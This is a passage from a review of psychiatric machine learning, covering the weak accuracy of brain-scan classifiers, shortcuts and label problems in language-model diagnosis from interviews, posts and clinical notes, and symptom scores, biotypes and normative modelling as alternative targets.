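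The effect sizes in the table are also a poor guide to whether a category is valid. Tobacco use disorder shows a larger effect than schizophrenia, but it is not the better-established illness. Autism shows almost no effect, although clinicians agree fairly well on its diagnosis and other scan measurements have identified it better than chance in new samples.

### Patterns that several disorders share

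A scan might also detect mental illness in general without detecting a particular diagnosis. *Five Different Psychiatric Disorders Share One Hidden Brain Glitch, Scans Reveal* (Dockrill, 2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues in *Communications Biology* that found such a pattern. The study included 1,620 people with ADHD, autism, bipolar disorder, depression or schizophrenia, and 1,691 healthy people.

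Li and colleagues studied grey matter, where the brain does most of its processing, and white matter, which carries signals between regions. They examined how much information the two tissues duplicate and how much emerges only from the two together. In patients, the balance shifted towards combined information in areas for sensation and movement, and towards duplication in areas for complex thought. This pattern accounted for 33.65% of the variation in the abnormalities across the five disorders, and it stayed much the same when any one disorder was left out.

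About two-thirds of the variation therefore lies outside the shared pattern. Some of the shared pattern may also come from poor sleep, psychiatric drugs or movement in the scanner, which are common in several of these groups, rather than from a shared illness.

Other comparisons have also found overlap. Cerri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross disorder comparison of brain structures among 4836 individuals with mental disorders*, used scans from ordinary clinical care and found that the cortex was slightly thinner across disorders, by 0.18 standard deviations. A difference that small would allow a balanced accuracy of only about 54%. But AlphaGalileo's *Multiscale Brain Mapping Reveals Common Roots and Distinct Features*, a press release about autism, ADHD and schizophrenia, reports a shared pattern as well as connectivity differences specific to each disorder, which were linked to distinct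 neurotransmitter systems.

These results fit the genetic evidence, which also shows partial overlap. They are stronger evidence against sharp biological borders between the disorders than against the disorders themselves. They also make comparisons with healthy volunteers harder to interpret, because a classifier that separates depressed people from healthy ones may have learned a pattern that also occurs in people with schizophrenia.

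Patients with the same diagnosis can also have unusual features in different brain regions. Researchers who mapped these regions in each patient found that they belonged to common circuits or networks in up to 56% of cases. A simple classifier that gives each region a fixed weight could easily miss what these patients have in common.

### How much weight does each explanation deserve?

For depression, unreliable diagnosis explains only a few percentage points of Winter and colleagues' result, and perhaps more in the UK Biobank. Poor measurement could explain more. The preprint estimates that if the connectivity data had a reliability of 0.5, removing the measurement noise would raise accuracy from 61.5% to 66.3%. Also correcting for a label kappa of 0.65 gives about 70%, roughly what the questionnaires achieved without any correction.

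This calculation can correct for noise in the scans, but not for scans that measure the wrong thing. If depression depends on chemistry that does not affect blood oxygen or anatomy, even a perfectly repeatable scan would fail to detect it. Because the scans have low accuracy and questionnaires do better, measuring the wrong thing is the most plausible of the explanations that do not count against the category.

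An invalid category would also explain the results, but they are only weak evidence for that explanation over the others. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that depression is or isn't a distinct condition. If current scans would do this badly 80% of the time when it is, and 95% of the time when it isn't, the result should lower their confidence that it is distinct from 50% to 46%. The 80% is a guess, but the failures among neurological diagnoses suggest it should be high. The failed searches for a gap between depression and normality are stronger evidence against a distinct condition, because they tested for the boundary directly.

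### What would count against a category?

*Framework for Brain-Derived Dimensions of Psychopathology* (2025) points out that psychiatrists haven't defined the diagnosis by any feature of the brain. A failed classifier is therefore less damaging to the diagnosis than it would be if they had.

Researchers could look for a zone of rarity in the scans, but current classifiers are too weak for that. Suppose that depression is completely distinct, that half the people in a study have it, and that the two groups' scan scores form bell curves with the same spread. A plot of everyone's scores has a dip in the middle only if the centres of the curves are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy above 84%. At 62%, the centres are only 0.61 standard deviations apart, so the scores form a single hump even though the illness is distinct. In the general population,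 where fewer people are ill, the curves would have to be even further apart to produce a dip.

A smooth distribution would therefore be evidence against a distinct category only if the measurement were good enough to reveal a gap. Researchers would also have to include people with mild symptoms, because a study that recruits only clear cases and very healthy volunteers creates an artificial gap.

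If a measurement reliably separated several disorders from each other but never separated depression from generalized anxiety, that would be a reason to doubt that those two are distinct. An October 2026 announcement from Keck School of Medicine of USC, *Global team launches largest-ever study of brain function across eight mental illnesses*, describes a project large enough to make such comparisons. Its results will be easier to interpret if the project's classifiers also work at hospitals whose data were not used in training.

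The most direct evidence against a diagnosis's usefulness would come from a rival way of grouping the same patients. If the rival grouping predicted who recovers and which drug helps each patient, and the diagnosis added nothing to those predictions, clinicians would have little reason to keep using the diagnosis for prediction.

High accuracy wouldn't prove a category valid. In Easley and colleagues' benchmark, classifiers separated the two age groups with up to 94% accuracy, but "aged 67 to 70" isn't a natural kind. The researchers had left out everyone in between. If ages follow a bell curve and the two groups lie about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the average, classifiers using the same scans would correctly place only about 74% of all participants above or below the average age. A depression classifier tested on severely ill patients and unusually healthy volunteers could also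 score highly for this reason, even if there were no boundary between the two groups.

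## Do models that read text, speech and health records avoid the problem?

Programs that analyze language often have higher published scores than programs that analyze brain scans. The most likely reason is that psychiatrists also diagnose from language. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, call psychiatry unique among medical specialties in how much its core method depends on patients describing their symptoms. A clinician who diagnoses depression has usually heard the patient describe their mood, sleep and appetite. A transcript of that conversation contains most of the evidence for the label, while a brain scan contains very little of it, if any.

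If this explanation is right, scores should be lower when the words relate less directly to the symptoms. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) reports such a difference for language models that rated the symptoms of people at high risk of schizophrenia. The models usually did better with interviews whose questions overlapped with the rating scale than with free-form conversations.

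In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) used interviews that did not ask directly about symptoms. Interviewers asked 555 people about recent stressful experiences, how they had coped and who had supported them. Each person also had a separate structured diagnostic interview, which supplied the labels. Five language models (Llama 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini) then answered yes or no for each disorder, based on transcripts of the stress interviews.

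| Disorder | People with the label | Accuracy of giving everyone the commoner answer | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 73% | 72% |
| Depression | 15% | 85% | 86% |
| PTSD | 23% | 77% | 81% |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 52% | 65% |

The models' answers correlated with the labels at between 0.16 and 0.38, so they did detect something. But an accuracy of 86% for depression is barely better than the 85% a program would have reached by always answering "no". Most of these models were small, and a stronger one might do better with the same transcripts.

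When GPT-4.1 Mini missed someone with PTSD or an anxiety disorder, its written explanation often mentioned symptoms but added that the person was coping well or had support. Zhu and colleagues worry that the models discount symptoms in such cases. But DSM diagnoses require distress or impairment as well as symptoms, so counting good functioning against a diagnosis isn't always a mistake.

### Social media posts

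When researchers label social media users by posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression", they often use people without such posts as the comparison group, including those who have depression but keep it private. The label therefore depends on whether someone is willing to announce a diagnosis, and a classifier may learn to recognize the kind of person who would announce one.

*Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* (2023) tested whether labels of this kind lead to a sound model. The classifier achieved a high F1 score of 0.91, but when the researchers examined the data qualitatively, they found major conceptual errors. The disclosures gave a narrow picture of what it is like to have a diagnosis, which made the classifier behave paradoxically. These problems didn't show up in the F1 score because the test labels came from the same kind of post as the training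 labels.

Tests on data from new groups of people are more revealing. Shani and Stade cite a 2019 study by Ernala and colleagues, who trained classifiers on three such substitutes for a diagnosis. The classifiers did well on people labelled in the same way but poorly on actual psychiatric patients. In 2020 Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze trained depression classifiers on one social media platform and tested them on others, and performance fell substantially. Some of that loss may come from differences in how people write on each platform rather than from the labels. Shani and Stade suggest comparing the substitute with a clinical diagnosis for at least some of the participants, which would directly measure how much of the problem comes from the labels.

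Language models now supply many of the labels as well. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) collected public Bluesky posts containing words related to suicide or mental health. They used Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to label whether each writer was disclosing suicidal thoughts or, in a second set of posts, mental distress more broadly. Two people then independently labelled a sample of the posts and settled their disagreements.

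| | Suicidal thoughts | Mental distress |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 276 | 250 |
| Kappa between the two people | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Kappa between Llama and the people's final label | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Disclosures according to Llama | 38 | 152 |
| Disclosures according to both Llama and the people | 36 | 42 |
| Disclosures that Llama missed | 29 | 1 |

Llama missed nearly half of the posts about suicidal thoughts, often because the writer had expressed them indirectly. For mental distress, it wrongly counted awareness campaigns, messages of support and casual uses of words like "depressing" as disclosures, so only 28% of the posts it flagged were genuine.

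Chhetri and colleagues then trained other classifiers on Llama's labels. The best one for mental distress reached an F1 of 0.905 when they tested it against more of Llama's labels. Llama scored 0.431 against human labels, and a classifier that copied it perfectly would get the same score. A classifier can sometimes be more accurate than its training labels if their errors are random, but Llama's errors follow a pattern that is easy to learn from the words in the post.

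The human labels also have limits. The two people who assigned them had backgrounds in computing and no clinical training, and they judged only whether a post disclosed distress. Even if a model matched their labels perfectly, that would not show that a post's writer had a disorder.

A language model's labels can be consistent without being valid. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, had GPT-4 label the same texts five times for biased patterns of thinking, such as assuming the worst. The five sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.78, while the people who first labelled these texts had agreed only about a third of the time. Yet experts who compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones showed no clear preference for either. Running one model five times is like asking one clinician the same question five times, so the high kappa shows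 only that GPT-4 labels the texts similarly each time.

### Recorded interviews

Much of the research on detecting depression from conversation uses DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews in American English. A person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character named Ellie, and chooses what she says from 191 prepared lines. The depression label comes from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, usually with the same cut-off of 10. A program that does well on DAIC-WOZ has therefore predicted a questionnaire result, which is a looser label than an interview diagnosis.

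Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one version of each of their models on the participants' words and another on only the words of the interviewer, Ellie. The versions trained on Ellie's words did better. Ellie asked people about past mental health problems, and if someone said they had been diagnosed with depression, she asked how long ago and whether they still went to therapy. The best model relied almost entirely on these follow-up questions. A second model did as well with only the second half of the interview, where such questions came up, as with the whole interview.

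The questions are a trace of an earlier diagnosis, like a prescription in a health record. Deleting Ellie's lines doesn't remove the trace completely, because the participant's answer ("yes, I still go") contains much of the same information.

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and added a separate test set. The table shows F1 scores averaged over depressed and non-depressed participants. The first model represents words and interviews as a network, and Longformer is a language model designed for long texts.

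| | Participant's words | Ellie's words |
|---|---|---|
| Network model, 35 development interviews | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Network model, 47 test interviews | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Longformer, 35 development interviews | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Longformer, 47 test interviews | 0.68 | 0.53 |

On the test interviews, Ellie's words gave the network model only a slight advantage, and Longformer did much better with the participants' words. The shortcut is therefore less dependable than the earlier results suggested. A bigger problem is that the network model using only participants' words scored 0.85 on the 35 development interviews but 0.59 on the test interviews. The researchers had tried several settings and kept the one that worked best on the development interviews, so luck probably inflated the 0.85, as it did scores in small brain-scan studies. Other teams have published scores of up to 0.96 on the same 35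 interviews.

A model can also infer a clinician's diagnosis from the interviewer's words. In ANDROIDS, a collection of 116 interviews with Italian speakers, clinicians assigned the labels using DSM-5 criteria. Longformer reached an F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. The network model focused on questions about family, work and the past week. Such questions are unlikely to reveal more about depression than the answers do, so the interviewers probably spoke to patients and healthy volunteers somewhat differently.

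### Diagnosis codes and clinical notes

Clinicians enter diagnosis codes in health records partly to get the visit paid for. If an insurer covers treatment for depression but not for grief, a clinician has a reason to record depression. Some clinicians may pick a vague code to spare a patient stigma, or leave an old code in place after changing their minds about the diagnosis. People who never reach a clinic have no code, so a developer could mistake them for healthy people. The codes also reflect racial differences in diagnosis.

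In 2016 Davis, Sudlow and Hotopf reviewed 39 studies that compared routinely recorded psychiatric diagnoses with a reference, such as a research interview or a careful review of the patient's notes. The reference confirmed a median of 76% of the recorded diagnoses. For most disorders the median kappa was around 0.5, and agreement was worse for anxiety disorders. Clerical errors mattered little compared with differences in clinical judgement, so tidier data entry would not help much. The 76% also leaves out patients whose disorder nobody recorded.

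Clinical notes contain much more detail than codes, and language models that read them can match the recorded diagnoses fairly well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 patients from six psychiatric centres in China. GPT-4 was the most accurate, and its ICD-10 diagnosis exactly matched the hospital's discharge record for 71.7% of patients. It did best with older adults and worse with adolescents.

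The researchers had removed the names of the admission diagnoses, but each note was still a psychiatrist's account of the patient's history, mood and thinking. A psychiatrist who already suspects schizophrenia will ask about voices and write down the answers. GPT-4 therefore worked from evidence that a clinician had selected and put into professional language, so the result has some of the circularity found in research on shortened autism assessments. Sun and colleagues also excluded 2,896 other patients for incomplete records or unclear diagnoses, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. A stricter test would give the model a recording of the admission interview and take the label from a second clinician who hadn't seen the notes.

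### How a language model learns the DSM

A general language model can return a diagnosis without first being given a set of labelled patients. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a large collection of text, usually with cross-entropy, the same loss that many diagnostic classifiers use. The best possible prediction under this loss is the probability of each word given the text before it. If a passage describes two weeks of low mood, insomnia and guilt and continues with "the diagnosis is", the ideal model would give "depression" the probability that people who write such passages go on to write that word.

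Textbooks, journal articles and patients' posts thus serve as labelled examples, although nobody collected them for that purpose. This is only an approximation, because developers later train the model to follow instructions, which changes its answers. Most of the writers use the DSM or the ICD, so the model learns the same categories. Some wrote before 2013 and used diagnoses such as Asperger's disorder, so a developer should tell the model which edition to follow. Training on many writers' text can average out their individual mistakes, but it can't correct a category they all took from the same manual.

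Written cases are the easiest way to test this ability. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 106 cases from a book that teaches DSM-5-TR diagnosis. The models found between 73% and 82% of the diagnoses the cases' authors had intended. Between 53% and 78% of the diagnoses they gave were among the intended ones, and most models gave too many. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most, with 257 diagnoses compared with the 163 intended.

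For each pair of diagnoses a model had given a patient, the researchers then asked it whether both were necessary or one explained the other. This step removed more wrong diagnoses than right ones. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials faced the same decision.

One case described a person with no disorder, and every model diagnosed one. But the models had been told that the patient had at least one diagnosis, so this single case is weak evidence that they would overdiagnose healthy people. The test is also easier than diagnosis in a clinic, because the cases were written to illustrate DSM categories and presumably include the details a student would need.

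### Can a language model conduct the interview?

With real patients, somebody has to obtain those details. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra conduct the interview in Persian, look up ICD-11 criteria and propose diagnoses. They first tested the system on 81 simulated patients based on real health records. Its first choice matched the psychiatrist's code in 60.5% of cases, seven more patients than the 51.9% matched when the same model worked from simpler instructions without the extra tools. GPT-5.6 Terra also played the patients, and the program that wrote their life stories had access to the diagnosis, which may have made the cases more typical than real ones.

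The researchers then tested the system in 101 interviews with volunteers. Two psychologists read each transcript and decided whether it supported any diagnosis. The full system agreed with them on this question in 79.6% of its interviews, and the simpler version in 65.4% of its own. Because the psychologists worked from the model's interviews, they couldn't consider symptoms it had failed to ask about.

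Lenz and colleagues examined an earlier step, in which a clinician decides which symptoms are present. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia, and three experts agreed on a rating for each of 100 symptoms. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro matched 72% of the ratings from transcripts, while 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, averaged 68% from video. For schizophrenia GPT-5.1 matched only 60%, partly because a transcript doesn't show a flat expression or restless movements, and it rated none of the nine such symptoms correctly. Video or audio could fix this weakness, and checking ratings symptom by symptom at least shows where a program and a clinician disagree.

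Two models with the same overall score can produce very different decisions. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with various instructions and scoring methods to create 880 automated raters. Each rated 189 interviews in which an operator had controlled a virtual interviewer, and Lin compared the ratings with PHQ-8 scores. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in the ratings, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%.

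For example, typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were about equally good at ranking people (AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80). Of every 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the PHQ-8, the Qwen version would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 positives. The Mistral version would flag 80 and miss one. The two versions differ much as the two imaginary clinics did. Some differences between raters had no medical basis. For instance, reversing the order of the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

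Using 40 labelled participants to adjust each rater's threshold raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and reduced how often two raters disagreed about a person from 40% to 20%. A developer who has labels from the place where the program will run can therefore fix much of the problem easily. But a general model seemed to avoid the need for such labels, and here the adjustment fits the raters to a questionnaire. The remaining disagreement is also about which people have more severe symptoms, which changing the thresholds can't resolve. Larger models ranked people better, so the leading commercial models, which Lin did not test, may disagree less.

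Lin also found little sign that the ratings were specific to depression. Only 4% of the raters tracked PHQ-8 scores significantly better than they tracked PTSD symptoms. The ratings may have reflected general distress, but participants' depression and PTSD scores correlated at 0.84, so these interviews can't show whether a model could tell the two conditions apart.

Evidence from ordinary practice is still scarce. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening or diagnosis. Thirteen used written cases or other simulations, and only two were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting the data.

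### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI looks for signs of mental illness on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show them:

- 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent
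- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

OpenAI's categories are not diagnoses. One of them, "emotional reliance", means attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and is not in the DSM. The company drew up the categories with advice from clinicians to decide how ChatGPT should respond. It can do that without knowing whether psychosis is one condition or several, but it still has to identify the right conversations.

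This is difficult when the signs are so rare. Suppose 200 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but also flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 700 people, or 0.07% of users, about 500 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. If they approved of about half the answers, this would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. OpenAI gives no figure for agreement about whether the user had symptoms, which could be higher or lower.

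OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. It gives no new estimate of how many show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but if the 0.07% still applied, the number would be about 630,000 a week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short, temporary notes that let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Extending them to mania would bring the system closer to making a diagnosis, because the DSM normally requires a manic episode to last at least a week, which a single conversation can rarely establish.

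## Would other training targets work better?

Most of the models described so far, whether they use scans or transcripts, learn to reproduce a diagnosis. Researchers could instead train them to predict how severe someone's symptoms are, which subtype of an illness they have, how far their brain departs from the norm, or what happens to them later. Van Oosterzee favours the last. To improve on a diagnosis, a target should be reliably measurable and independent of the disputed category, and models trained on it should work on new groups of people.

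### Symptom scores and dimensions

A score can look more reliable than a diagnosis only because of how the two reliabilities are calculated. In an earlier example, two clinicians' impressions of severity had a correlation of 0.43, and their diagnoses had a kappa of 0.28. If a researcher asked them for severity ratings instead of diagnoses, the reported reliability would rise from 0.28 to 0.43, although their judgement would be no better.

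Scores have an advantage over labels because they keep information that a cut-off throws away. Suppose a scan measurement has a correlation of 0.37 with severity. Its correlation with a label for the more severe half of the population is 0.30, and a researcher needs about 57% more people to detect it than with the score. If the label covers only the most severe tenth, the correlation is 0.22 and the researcher needs nearly three times as many people as with the score.

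HiTOP scores also gain reliability by combining many answers. If a single question has a reliability of 0.4, the sum of ten such questions has a reliability of 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87. RDoC measures can fare worse, because some of them are differences, such as how much longer a person takes to respond to a threatening face than to a neutral one. If the two response times have the same spread, each has a reliability of R, and they have a correlation of r, then

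reliability of the difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If two measurements have equal variances, reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtraction removes much of what the two measurements share and keeps the errors in both.

A dimension is also a construct, because someone has to choose the questions or task used to measure it. Montero-Espinoza's objection to RDoC also applies to dimensions, because many studies measure them with scales written for one diagnosis, such as the Hamilton scale for depression.

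Brain scans have predicted these scores about as poorly as they predict diagnoses. *Multimodal fusion of brain imaging and proteomics reveals a brain–body pathway* (2026) tested brain measures linked to depression on outside data. The measures correlated at 0.24 with Hamilton scores in 242 patients, and at 0.10 with the number of depressive symptoms in a general sample of 1,084 people. A correlation of 0.24 would put about 58% of patients on the correct side of the median.

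In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took an approach closer to RDoC. They scanned 801 people with depression or anxiety, at rest and during tasks that involved emotional faces or self-control, and calculated 41 measures of six brain circuits. The circuit measures correlated significantly with 21% of the symptom measures and 10% of the measures of cognitive test performance. In a sample this large, even a correlation of about 0.1 can be significant, so the circuit measures are far from being able to replace symptom measures.

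### The depression biotypes of 2017

If depression is a mixture of conditions, a better target might be the particular condition a patient has. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find such subtypes. They started with about 35,000 connectivity values from brain scans of each of 220 patients with treatment-resistant depression, and kept the fewer than 200 that correlated most strongly with symptoms. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the scan values and a weighted sum of the symptom ratings that correlate as strongly as possible. They found two such pairs of sums and grouped the patients by the two sums of scan values.

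This produced four "biotypes" with different symptoms. The biotypes also predicted who would improve with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which stimulates part of the brain with a magnetic coil.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same steps with 187 Dutch patients. Their two pairs of scores had correlations of 0.99 and 0.97, higher than in the original study. But when they shuffled the symptom ratings, pairing each scan with another patient's symptoms, 64% of the shuffles gave a first correlation at least as high. In patients held out of the analysis, the two correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

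The number of measurements explains much of this. In a sample of n people, the best-fitting weighted sum of p random predictors will on average explain p / (n − 1) of the variation in any outcome. Dinga and colleagues had 150 scan values for 187 people, so random numbers would explain about 81% of the variation in a single symptom, a correlation of 0.90. Their correlation could go even higher because canonical correlation analysis also adjusts the weights of the 17 symptoms, and the 150 values had been selected for matching those symptoms best.

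The clusters had a similar problem, because a clustering program returns groups whether or not the data contain any. Dinga and colleagues' best solution had three clusters. They simulated patients from a single bell-shaped distribution, with no groups in it, and ran the same program. The simulated clusters were at least as distinct as the real ones in 45% of the datasets by one measure of separation, and in 19% by another. Leaving out a single real patient could also noticeably change the results.

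This doesn't prove the original biotypes wrong. Many of the Dutch patients had an anxiety disorder, and 30% were not currently depressed. Dinga and colleagues also didn't try to reproduce the TMS result. In 92 further patients, the 2017 study found that the biotypes had symptom profiles like those in the first group, which would be unlikely if scans and symptoms were unrelated. But the study never tested whether its patients formed separate groups, so the evidence for a link between connectivity and symptoms is better than the evidence for four kinds of depression.

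### Newer subtypes

Tozzi and colleagues applied Dinga and colleagues' tests to their own data and found six biotypes. The groups were more distinct than clusters from data with a single bell-shaped distribution (p = 0.016). None of the three sets of measurements taken from earlier biotype studies passed this test when tried on the same patients.

A continuous distribution with an irregular shape could also pass the test, so passing it is weaker evidence for separate types than it seems. The six groups had an average silhouette score of 0.065, where 1 means the groups are perfectly separate and 0 means patients are as close to the nearest other group as to their own. Many patients must therefore lie near a boundary. When the researchers repeatedly left out 20% of the patients and regrouped the rest, the new groupings had an average agreement of 0.35 with the original one, where 0 is chance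 and 1 is identical.

The biotypes also differed in their response to treatment. For example, 64% of patients with an overactive cognitive control circuit responded to the antidepressant venlafaxine, a higher rate than in the other biotypes. But the treatment data covered 250 patients across five treatments and six biotypes, an average of about eight patients per combination. The p-value for venlafaxine was 0.034, and with so many comparisons, a few results like this would be expected by chance. Tozzi and colleagues call for tests in new datasets and for trials that assign treatment by biotype.

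*Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used much more data. The researchers trained a neural network to separate patterns specific to depression from patterns that patients share with healthy people, then clustered 1,590 patients by the depression-specific patterns. They found two subtypes, one of 802 patients with higher than normal activity in several brain areas and one of 788 with lower than normal activity in much the same areas. They again found two subtypes in a separate dataset of 1,248 patients.

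Splitting a continuum in half would also produce two groups of nearly equal size, one above the average and one below, in every new dataset. The replication therefore shows that activity varies among patients in a consistent way, but not that there are two kinds of patient.

The link with treatment is more promising. In one outside sample, 92% of the first subtype responded to medication, compared with 74% of the second. The first subtype also improved more after TMS in three small samples. But these patients had been ill for less time on average, and a shorter illness was also associated with a better response, so the scan may partly reflect how long someone has been depressed. When Zheng and colleagues used the same brain features to predict the outcome of TMS at sites left out of training, the predictions failed. Predictions for medication generalized somewhat better.

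The number of subtypes still varies from study to study. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) found three in each of two datasets. A subtype that one team reproduces with its own method may not appear when another team uses a different method.

Diabetes researchers have had this problem on a larger scale. According to *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (2026), at least 22 studies with about 88,000 people have replicated four subtypes of type 2 diabetes. But some of these studies assigned new patients to the closest original cluster, and others set the number of clusters to four in advance, so neither procedure could have shown that there were three subtypes, or none.

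Autism researchers have used questionnaires as well as scans. *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs* (Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues, 2025) sorted 5,392 autistic children into four classes using 239 questionnaire answers and scores. One class had fewer difficulties than other autistic children in every area and another had more, which could be a difference in severity. The other two differed in their pattern of difficulties. Developmental delays were common in one, while the other had few delays but more trouble with attention, anxiety and disruptive behaviour.

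The classes held up well in a second group of 861 children whom clinicians had assessed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two groups' patterns. They also matched genetic data that the researchers hadn't used to form them. For example, children in the two classes with the most ADHD diagnoses had a higher genetic risk of ADHD than the children's non-autistic siblings. These results are good evidence that the questionnaires measure something real. But any division that put children with more ADHD symptoms together would show the same genetic difference, so it doesn't show that the four classes are separate conditions. Every child in the study also already had an autism diagnosis, so the subtypes still depend on the disputed definition of autism, even if they divide the diagnosed children sensibly.

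### Distance from the norm

Researchers can describe how patients differ without sorting them into groups. In normative modelling, they first use a reference sample to estimate what a brain measurement should be for someone of a given age and sex, and how much it normally varies. Each patient then gets a score:

deviation = (measured value − expected value) / normal spread

This works like a child's growth chart. Suppose part of the cortex is 2.3 mm thick in two patients, one aged 70 and the other 25. If the expected thickness is 2.4 mm at 70 and 2.6 mm at 25, with a normal spread of 0.1 mm at both ages, the older patient has an ordinary score of −1 and the younger one an extreme score of −3.

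Tozzi and colleagues used a simple version of this, expressing each circuit measure as a distance from the average of healthy volunteers. The attention circuit was more strongly connected than normal in one biotype of 169 patients and more weakly connected in another of 161. A third group of 44 did not differ markedly from the norm in any circuit. *Autism subtypes identified using cross-species functional connectivity analyses* (2026) similarly describes one group of autistic people with unusually low connectivity and another with unusually high connectivity. These groups were found in scans of 940 autistic people, split into discovery and replication sets, although both sets came from the same 38 data collections.

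An ordinary classifier can miss patients who deviate from the norm in opposite directions. If half the patients are one standard deviation above the norm and half are one below, their average is normal, and a classifier that checks for only high or only low values is right 50% of the time. One that checks for distance in either direction reaches a balanced accuracy of 60%. This may partly explain why simple scan classifiers do badly, and it fits the earlier finding that patients with the same diagnosis have unusual features in different regions.

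The method needs no diagnosis for the patients, but researchers have to decide who belongs in the reference sample. If they exclude everyone who has ever had a psychiatric diagnosis, their definition of normal still depends on psychiatric categories. An unusual score also doesn't mean that someone is ill. By definition, 5% of healthy people fall outside the normal 95% range on any one measure. With 41 independent measures, 88% of healthy people would fall outside it on at least one. To make deviations a useful target, researchers need outcome data that show which ones matter for people's lives.

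### Predicting who gets better

Response to treatment seems an ideal target, because it is what a doctor wants to know. The best-known test of models that predict it is in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024), which used four-week results for 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models used 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would be in remission, meaning that none of eight core symptoms was worse than mild.

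| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients as in training | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

The 72% comes from testing models on their own training examples, so the common description of the result as a fall from high accuracy to chance is misleading. The fairer comparison is between 60% and 54%. The models were never very accurate, and they lost more than half of their small advantage over guessing when applied to another trial.

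Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because the patients were too different from one another, because the trials hadn't collected the right information, or because outcomes depend too much on the setting. The diagnosis may be responsible for the first problem, since "schizophrenia" covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models also did badly when applied across the most similar trials.

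*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that the models had too many useless inputs. The researchers used 33 inputs (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo) and data from 18 trials. A combination of five models reached a balanced accuracy of 60% after training on only 384 patients, and 63% after training on 4,384. It reached 68% on three further trials that were not used in training. When the researchers added random numbers to the inputs of two simpler models, accuracy fell from 58% to 54% for one and from 61% to 53% for the other.

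The 33 inputs had already shown promise in earlier analyses, partly of the same data, so the results from the 18 trials may be slightly too high. The 68% figure is harder to dismiss. Chekroud and colleagues' warning about testing within one trial still applies, but their results don't show that treatment outcomes are unpredictable.

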